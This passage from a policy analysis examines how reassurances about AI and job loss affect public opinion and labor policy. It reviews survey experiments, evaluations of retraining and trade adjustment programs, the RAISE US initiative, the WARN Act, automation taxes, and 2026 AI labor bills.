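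Positive messages about topics other than jobs can also weaken support for regulation. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed 2,142 Americans either favorable or unfavorable accounts of AI's effects on the environment. The favorable accounts lowered support for regulating AI and raised support for subsidizing its adoption.

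Workers may respond better to money than to forecasts. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024) reports an experiment in which the prospect of financial incentives improved workers' views of automation, while the prospect of more say over how employers use it had no significant effect. Amazon sponsored the research, but the researchers designed the survey independently. The finding is consistent with the West Coast longshoremen's 1960 bargain.

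### Experiments that tested only alarm

In several well-known experiments, researchers told people that machines threatened jobs but never told anyone that jobs were safe. The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three such studies for her paper "No Rage Against the Machines" to test whether people would stop blaming immigration and trade once they learned how many jobs automation might take. According to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), they did not, nor did they become more supportive of retraining. The information did make them see automation as a greater threat to American jobs.

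Zhang and Anil Menon later tested whether giving a date for automation would change people's views. In March 2024 they surveyed 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected AI capable of replacing many kinds of workers, from software engineers to nurses, in 2026, 2030 and 2060 respectively. A control group received no date. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that support for retraining, a basic income and other policies barely changed. Only the 2060 date significantly increased worry about losing a job, perhaps because people found it more believable.

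This suggests that precise early dates, such as those Dario Amodei and Mustafa Suleyman gave, may not frighten people more than distant ones. But the study could have missed a modest effect on policy views. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 610 people, and the margin of error for the difference between two groups on a yes-or-no question would be five to six points. The study would probably not have detected a shift of 2.6 points, like the one the optimistic politician produced.

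Warnings about automation seem more likely to raise support for redistribution when they include someone to blame. Jeffrey (2021) found in *Automation and the Future of Work* that people who learned their own jobs were vulnerable did not want more redistribution, and some wanted less. When they also read that the rich were benefiting from automation at workers' expense, support for several redistributive policies rose, especially among the better educated. The radicals who answered Knight in the 1830s made a similar argument about who received the income from machines.

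In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, however, Golin and Rauh found that giving workers estimates of the risk of job loss in their own occupations changed how much taxation and government support they wanted. This may differ from Zhang's result because the two studies asked about different policies, and people who want higher taxes don't necessarily want retraining or fewer imports.

People worried about technology may want to slow it down more than they want compensation. Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022), in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, found that concerned workers favored slowing innovation but showed little extra demand for compensation. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, found that people who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay job losses over ones that help workers adapt. If this pattern holds,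 a company that fears limits on its product has more reason to calm the public than one that fears higher unemployment benefits.

None of this shows what reassurance does. People who ignore a warning because they have heard it many times might still welcome good news, and Arntz and colleagues found that pessimists became less worried about unemployment after receiving good news.

### Trust and broken promises

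AI companies start with little public trust. LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey* reports that only 15 percent of Americans surveyed by Anthropic trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, while 43 percent trusted independent experts. More than 70 percent wanted the government to help regulate AI. The trust question did not cover employment forecasts, but people who do not trust a company to decide how to use AI may well doubt what it says about AI's effect on their jobs.

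The source of the reassurance limits what the experiments can show about real campaigns. Arntz and colleagues tested a reassurance that came from academic research, and 87 percent of the people who rated the information they had read found it trustworthy. The same message might have much less effect if it came from a company that sells the technology. Researchers could test this by giving everyone an identical message and varying only the name of the sponsor. They could also measure whether people trusted the sponsor more or less after reading it, since a reassurance that sounds self-serving could reduce trust in the sponsor even if it calms some readers.

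The most relevant studies of whether broken promises reduce trust come from outside the debate about automation. In *Trust and Breach of the Psychological Contract* (1996), the management researcher Sandra Robinson followed 125 newly hired managers for two and a half years. Managers who thought their employer had broken its promises trusted it less afterwards, though the decline was smaller among those who had trusted it more at the start. If the same is true of the public, AI companies have little existing trust to limit the decline when they break a promise.

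Losing a job can damage trust even when nobody has made a promise. The sociologist James Laurence (2015) studied people born in Britain in 1958 and found that those who lost jobs through events such as redundancy or restructuring were less likely to trust other people at least nine years later. Government aid may soften the political reaction to job losses. In *Costly Jobs* (2011), the political scientist Yotam Margalit found that President George W. Bush lost support in 2004 in places where foreign trade had eliminated jobs, but lost less where more displaced workers qualified for federal aid.

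These findings make it plausible that failed reassurances reduce later trust, but they are indirect. Robinson studied promises to individual employees, Laurence measured trust in people generally, and Margalit measured votes. The historical evidence is also inconclusive. Coal miners turned against their union's leaders after mechanization, but they had also lost jobs, pensions and health cards, any of which could have angered them even without a broken promise. A direct test would follow workers after a new machine was introduced and compare three groups: those whose employers made specific promises about it and kept them, those who lost their jobs after a broken promise, and those who lost similar jobs after no promise.

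### Why a poll after a campaign is not enough

TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026) described technology leaders' attempts to calm fears about jobs as not very effective. It cited Pew figures showing that the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 55 percent in 2026. But concern might have risen further without the reassurances. Over the same five years, young people also saw ChatGPT arrive, several executives predict mass job losses, and hiring slow in some of the occupations they hoped to enter. Pew's question was about AI in daily life, so answers could also change for reasons unrelated to work.

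A company can just as easily overestimate the effect of its advertisements. Suppose it advertises in one city, and the share of residents who expect AI to eliminate jobs falls from 60 to 54 percent. If the share fell from 60 to 55 percent in similar cities without the advertisements, because hiring had improved everywhere, the advertisements account for only one of the six percentage points.

A sponsor could test whether its campaign worked by running the advertisements in randomly chosen cities and surveying people in those cities and others before the campaign, soon after it and several months later. It would need large samples. Annenberg's poll of 1,330 people has a margin of error of about three and a half points, which is larger than the effect of the optimistic statement that Battiston and colleagues tested. Researchers comparing two groups would need more than 5,000 people in each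 to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size.

Such a study could also measure the effect of repetition, which the survey experiments leave out. Their participants read a short text once, and those in Battiston and colleagues' experiment had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. Television viewers in the 1950s could watch the manufacturers' *Industry on Parade* every week for years, though probably with less attention. Repetition might strengthen a small effect or bore people, and viewers would also hear from unions, newspapers and neighbors who had lost their jobs.

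## Which labor policies survived the reassurances and which were dropped

The effects of the optimistic statement that Battiston and colleagues tested disappeared within about two months. Laws usually take much longer than that to pass or fail, so evidence that a message moved opinion does not show that it stopped a law. A policy counts as a *foreclosed policy* if lawmakers or officials seriously considered it, opponents used a reassurance to argue against it, and no other cause explains its defeat equally well.

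Ruling out other causes is usually the hardest part, because employers who dislike a bill tend to use every argument they have. The test can also miss influence that keeps a bill from being drafted at all, as may happen when legislators already believe that displaced workers will soon find jobs.

The 30-hour week bill of 1933 and the income floor proposed in 1966 do not count as policies dropped because of the reassurances. The bill failed before the main campaign began, and senators later blocked the income floor over its cost and design.

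### What retraining has achieved

Retraining is the remedy most compatible with reassurance. People who say that new jobs are coming can easily support it, because in their view displaced workers only lack the right skills. It does not slow automation, and taxpayers usually pay for it. Congress has replaced the 1962 retraining law four times but has always kept a retraining program in place.

The first evaluations made the 1962 program look better than it was. Bell, Orr and colleagues (1995) explain in *Methods Used to Evaluate Employment and Training Programs in the Past* that some researchers compared trainees' earnings before and after the course. But people tend to enroll just after losing a job. If a welder who normally earned $6,000 a year made $4,000 in the year he was laid off and $6,000 after a course, these researchers would attribute the $2,000 increase to the course, though his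 earnings might have recovered anyway. Ashenfelter and Card tried to correct for this problem in data on the program that replaced the 1962 program in 1973. They estimated a larger gain for women than for men. The estimate for men, about $300 a year, depended on their assumptions about how people came to enroll.

A randomized trial avoids the problem, and the government eventually paid for a large one. Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* reports that staff in 28 randomly chosen areas enrolled more than 35,000 people, mostly in 2012. One group could get everything the program offered, including training. A second could get personal help from staff but no training money from the program for 15 months. A third could get only the basic services open to everyone at a job center.

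Personal help from staff raised earnings over 30 months by $3,300 to $7,100 per person, or 7 to 20 percent, depending on the data source. Mathematica judged it cost-effective for both taxpayers and job seekers. The offer of training money seemed to add nothing, but that result is not conclusive because the program offered to pay for training for only a minority of people, and those in the other groups could still find courses elsewhere. Thirty months is also a short time to measure the effect of training on people who spend the first year in class.

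Trade adjustment assistance, which Congress created in 1962 for workers who lost their jobs to imports, is a closer precedent for AI. The government wanted the trade and promised to help the people harmed by it. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) reports that officials approved none of the first 26 applications and certified nobody until November 1969. A 2012 evaluation found that participants had nearly caught up with similar unemployed workers after four years, but had not made up the pay they lost while training. It estimated the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant.

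Later research was more favorable. Some government investigators approved many more applications than others, and which one a worker got was largely a matter of luck. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, by the economist Benjamin Hyman, used these differences to come close to a random trial. Among 300,000 workers, those whose applications succeeded earned $50,000 more over the next ten years, although trainees gave up about $10,000 while they studied. This is better evidence than the 2012 study, which covered only four years and overlapped with the Great Recession. But the annual gains shrank over time in states where training was short.

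The program also offered wage insurance to workers over 50 who took lower-paid jobs. Hyman and two colleagues compared people just above and just below the age limit. They found that wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percent in the first two years and raised total earnings by $18,000 over four years. The insurance returned more to the government than it cost.

The program's biggest failure was reaching so few people. Imports from China may have eliminated up to two million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. Between 2004 and 2006, the program covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. Unions called it "burial insurance", and Congress let the program lapse in 2022.

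Leibenluft adds that the program's existence became an excuse to avoid trade policies that might have prevented some of the job losses, such as special safeguards against surges of Chinese imports. If he is right, promising help can block a policy as effectively as promising that no help will be needed. But presidents also had diplomatic reasons not to use the safeguards, so this case does not clearly pass the test either.

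### Can workers exposed to AI retrain?

The current federal program, the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014, mostly helps people look for work. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) analyzed 23 million records from 2017 onward. Only about 5 percent of participants received any training. Among those whose jobs before and after the program were recorded, 45 percent returned to the same industry and 27 percent to the same occupation. Few moved into less routine work, so the program did little to protect them from the kind of automation common in those years.

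People in apprenticeships did best, though they may have been more employable to begin with. The results for everyone were probably worse than reported, because the success index leaves out people who found no job.

Recent results for workers in occupations exposed to AI look better. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, matched trainees with similar people who received only job-search help. Trainees from exposed occupations earned about $1,470 more per quarter, a large gain for a group that had been earning around $40,000 a year. Those who trained for jobs also exposed to AI gained 29 percent less than those who chose more general training. A later version with data through 2024 found that the gain for exposed workers had risen from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024, mainly because more of them moved into occupations less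 exposed to AI.

The first version of these estimates counted only people with earnings in every quarter studied, so it shows how much training raised pay among people who found work, not whether training helped people find work. The gains were concentrated in years when employers were short of staff. If AI eliminated many jobs at once, trainees would face a much weaker job market, and Henry Ford II's 1962 objection that retraining creates no jobs would matter more.

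Retraining budgets are also tiny compared with what workers lose. The Hamilton Project (2023), a Washington policy group, estimates that workers displaced from long-held jobs typically lose 15 to 25 percent of their annual earnings for the rest of their working lives, a total of about $220,000. Jacobs and Canedy report that about 200,000 people a year receive federal training vouchers at a total cost of $500 million. That is $2,500 each, or about 1 percent of the typical loss. *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, likewise concluded that such programs spend too little to offset much of the lost earnings.

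### RAISE US

In June 2026 a group of companies and foundations offered to pay for some of this help themselves. Gina Raimondo, a Democratic former commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a Republican former governor of Indiana, launched a nonprofit called RAISE US with commitments of more than $500 million. According to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026), its main partners include Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation, and it began work with the governors of Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. By late October the total had passed $735 million, according to Allen's *RAISE US, new group to help steer AI-era workforce* (2026). The new donors included Google, Walmart and AT&T, which once spoke publicly of retraining its telephone operators.

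Raimondo called earlier retraining efforts "ineffective", and the group also plans to try other approaches. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big companies aim to ease AI transition for American workers* (2026) describes a "service year" for high school graduates in Maryland, wage insurance in other states, and advice for companies that want to reassign staff instead of dismissing them. Wage insurance is sensible to test because it has some of the best evidence behind it. Jane Oates, who ran federal training programs under President Obama, complained that Raimondo had overlooked good programs that states already run.

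PYMNTS reports that RAISE US will spend its first $500 million over three to four years. That is $125 million to $167 million a year, a quarter to a third of what the government spends on training vouchers. At the federal price, $500 million would buy 200,000 vouchers, while American employers lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people in a typical month. Holcomb said that even a billion dollars "wouldn't be enough". The government's new plans are no larger. Digital Watch's *US agencies launch national AI workforce initiative* reports a proposal for up to $224 million to set up as many as 56 centers that would coordinate AI training, or about $4 million each.

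RAISE US is only partly a reassurance campaign, since Raimondo expects AI to create new jobs and industries but also warns of "a window where people could get hurt". Its donors have an interest in how the public sees AI, and two of them, IBM and Workday, have cited AI as a reason for job cuts. But the group's policy lab takes no corporate money, and Raimondo says that federal action will eventually be necessary. So far there is no sign that lawmakers have dropped a bill because of RAISE US. The trade program is a reason to keep checking, especially if RAISE US's donors start citing the group when they oppose taxes or layoff rules.

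### The 1988 law on advance notice

Workers who know a layoff is coming can look for another job while they still have a paycheck. Congressional investigators who studied plant closings and large layoffs from 1983 and 1984 found that blue-collar workers typically got about a week's warning.

Members of Congress had been introducing bills to require advance notice of closings since 1974. The US Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers opposed the bills, saying that companies needed to act quickly when business was bad and that news of a closing would scare away lenders, customers and the best employees. The House rejected a notice bill by five votes in November 1985. In May 1988 President Reagan, who wanted notice to remain voluntary, vetoed a major trade bill largely because it required notice.

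Congress then passed the requirement as a separate bill, by 72 votes to 23 in the Senate and 286 to 136 in the House. Both margins were large enough to override another veto, it was an election year, and the idea was popular. Reagan let the bill become law without his signature. Even the 1985 defeat would not have counted as a policy foreclosed by reassurance, because employers had argued mainly about cost and flexibility and had not relied on a promise that displaced workers would be fine.

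The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act generally requires employers with at least 100 full-time workers to give 60 days' notice before closing a plant or unit if at least 50 people at one site will lose their jobs. They must give the same notice for other layoffs that affect at least 500 people at a site, or at least 50 people who make up 33 percent or more of its full-time workforce. A company with 300 full-time workers at one site could therefore dismiss 90 of them across several departments without notice.

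Employers can also give less notice after an unforeseeable event, or while seeking money to keep a plant open. The Labor Department does not enforce the law, so workers have to sue, and they can usually recover at most 60 days' pay and benefits. Federal auditors found that in 2001 employers gave notice in only about a third of the closings and layoffs that seemed to require it.

The law is better suited to factory closings than to the way AI is likely to reduce office work. A firm that stops replacing people who quit never has to give notice, however small its staff becomes. Employers that do give notice generally don't have to explain why they are cutting the jobs.

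In March 2025, New York added a box to its layoff notice form for employers to tick if automation or other new technology contributed to a layoff. By that summer the state had received hundreds of notices, and no employer had ticked it. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require large companies and federal agencies to report every quarter on the people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and on the positions they had left empty because of it.

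Counting unfilled positions would be an improvement, since young people seem to be most at risk. But employers would still decide what counts as AI-related. If a bank buys AI software and cuts 100 clerks in a year when fewer people apply for loans, it could truthfully attribute the cuts to either. Companies also have reasons to overstate or hide AI's role. Researchers would probably learn more from payroll records linked to data on when each firm adopted AI than from employers' explanations.

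### Taxes on automation

Dockworkers obtained something close to an automation tax in 1960, when an arbitrator let shipping companies use containers in the port of New York if they paid between 35 cents and $1 a ton into a fund for longshoremen. In 1981 the machinists' union proposed a national tax on machines that displaced workers. Bill Gates, the founder of Microsoft, suggested in 2017 that a robot doing a $50,000 job should be taxed much as the worker had been. Two years later Bill de Blasio, then the mayor of New York and a presidential candidate, proposed charging companies several years of payroll taxes for each worker they replaced through automation. He also wanted to require companies to get a permit before automating, according to MIT Sloan Management Review.

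The argument for a tax on automation is that the government already taxes employers for hiring people. Suppose a clerk earns $50,000 a year and her employer pays another 7.65 percent, or $3,825, in payroll tax. Software that does the same work costs $52,000 a year. The software uses $2,000 more of the economy's resources than the clerk does, but her employer saves $1,825 by replacing her. A 7.65 percent tax on the software would raise its cost to $55,978, and she would keep her job.

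If the software cost $20,000, the same tax would add only $1,530 and she would lose her job anyway. A modest automation tax therefore mostly stops machines that are barely better than the people they would replace, the kind Acemoglu and Restrepo consider worst for workers. When the machine is far better, the tax only raises money, which the government could spend on the people the machine displaces.

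American tax law favors machines over labor. In 2020 Acemoglu, Restrepo and Andrea Manera estimated that the effective tax rate was more than 25 percent on labor and about 5 percent on equipment and software. Congress went further in 2025, when it made permanent the rule that lets businesses deduct the full cost of new equipment at once.

Most economists are still wary of taxing machines. In the standard theory, governments should tax people's incomes or spending rather than production, because that leaves more to share out. A tax in one country may also send production to another. Some recent models do support a small or temporary tax. Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles concluded that governments should tax robots only while workers too old to change occupations are still in the labor force. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning calculated that the best tax rate on robots is only about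 1 to 4 percent. These models assume that governments cannot easily identify and compensate the people who lost out, which is realistic given the history of trade assistance.

Deciding what to tax is harder still. A welding robot is easy to recognize, but a spreadsheet also replaces clerks, and a dishwasher replaces kitchen staff. A tax on cash machines in the 1990s would have discouraged a technology that helped keep tellers employed. Taxing AI companies' revenue or the computing power they use avoids having to define a robot. The Philadelphia Inquirer mentions proposals to shift taxes from payrolls to computing power. But such a tax would fall equally on a hospital looking for new drugs and a call center dismissing its staff. Charging employers for each job they automate targets displacement more directly, but again requires determining why a job disappeared.

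The strongest candidate for a policy dropped because of the reassurances is a robot tax proposed in the European Parliament. Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, wrote a report on robots that suggested considering a tax to fund support or retraining for displaced workers. In February 2017 the Parliament adopted the report but removed the tax. The International Federation of Robotics, which had been telling governments for years that robots create jobs, had argued that the tax would harm competitiveness and employment. Delvaux said that the parties who voted it down had refused to consider possible harm to the job market.

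This meets the first two parts of the test. But legislators also worried about losing industry to Asia and America, nobody had a good definition of a robot, and the Parliament cannot impose taxes. The reassurance probably helped defeat the proposal, but the worry about competition explains the vote at least as well.

Public opposition cannot explain why these taxes fail so often. In a 2017 Pew survey cited by MIT Sloan Management Review, 85 percent of Americans favored limiting robots to hazardous work, a much stricter measure than a tax.

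### AI and labor bills in 2026

The federal government had done little by the autumn of 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in June that Congress had failed to address possible disruption from AI and that the White House had played down the chance of widespread job losses. In late October Raimondo told Allen that federal action "isn't remotely keeping pace" with Americans' anxiety. Any federal bill not passed by the start of January 2027, including Hawley and Warner's, will lapse with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

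| Policy | Example | Main argument against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting AI layoffs | Hawley and Warner's bill, November 2025 | Paperwork, and the difficulty of identifying the cause |
| Shorter hours | Senator Bernie Sanders's 32-hour week bill, March 2024 | Higher labor costs |
| Income support | Sanders's public fund holding half the stock of top AI companies | Confiscation, and the expectation that new jobs will appear |
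| Bargaining over AI | New York's 2024 law on its own agencies' use of AI | Less freedom for managers to reorganize work |

Sanders's 32-hour bill would have lowered the weekly overtime threshold from 40 hours to 32 over four years, without letting employers cut weekly pay. A worker who earns the same for 32 hours as for 40 costs 25 percent more per hour, so output per hour would have to rise by 25 percent to keep costs level. Bill Cassidy, the senior Republican on the committee, said that the change would destroy some employers, an objection based on cost rather than on a reassurance about jobs. The committee held a hearing, but the bill went no further in that Congress.

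Supporters of these measures have made weak claims too. In an October 2025 report, Sanders's committee staff called for a 32-hour week and a robot tax, and warned that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. The staff got that figure by asking ChatGPT to assess job descriptions. It reflects ChatGPT's output about which tasks machines can do but, like the 47 percent estimate of 2013, does not forecast how many people will be out of work.

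Reassurance matters most in the argument about income support. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said an economy in which people live on government payments instead of working was a fantasy of the left. Raimondo and her colleagues also oppose universal basic income, partly because work gives people more than wages, and they plan to help people into new jobs. Both positions depend on there being enough new jobs. Jack Malde, a workforce researcher quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, thought long-term income support might be necessary even if retraining improved.

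The Century Foundation, a progressive think tank, made a narrower proposal to extend trade adjustment assistance to people who lose their jobs to technology. The Labor Department would keep a list of affected occupations to help decide who qualified. Leibenluft prefers to help displaced workers whatever the cause, because officials spent years rejecting people who could not prove they had lost their jobs because of imports. Proving that AI was responsible would often be harder.

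The states have done somewhat more. New York's 2024 law protects state employees from losing their jobs or bargaining rights when agencies adopt AI, but it does not cover private companies. When RAISE US began, Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, said his state had written worker protections into law with its CART Act. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome. He argued on grounds of competitiveness, rather than jobs, that a patchwork of rules would hold the country back.

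### The cost of acting on a false alarm

A needless rule can also hurt workers. If a tax on automation slowed productivity growth by a tenth of a percentage point a year, the United States would produce about 1 percent less after ten years. At the economy's current size, that is roughly $300 billion a year, far more than the country spends on retraining. Congress would have caused a similar loss in 1964 if it had believed "The Triple Revolution" and used licenses to restrict computers, just before a boom in private hiring.

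Individuals can also lose money by acting on an alarm. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists, because software would outperform them within five years or perhaps ten. Many hospitals were short of radiologists in 2025, even though software had become good at reading many kinds of scan. A student who avoided radiology because of his advice missed out on a well-paid career. Retraining carries a similar risk. Workers in the trade program gave up about $10,000 in pay while they studied, and someone who leaves a job that was never in danger may not earn that back.

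If AI turns out to displace few people, a reporting law will have wasted some of employers' time, and wage insurance will have paid out little. A tax on computing power would cost much more, because it would apply whether or not anyone lost a job. Lawmakers can reduce that risk by passing a measure now that takes effect only if conditions worsen. Congress has done this since 1970 with extended unemployment benefits, which begin in a state when its unemployment rises past a set level.
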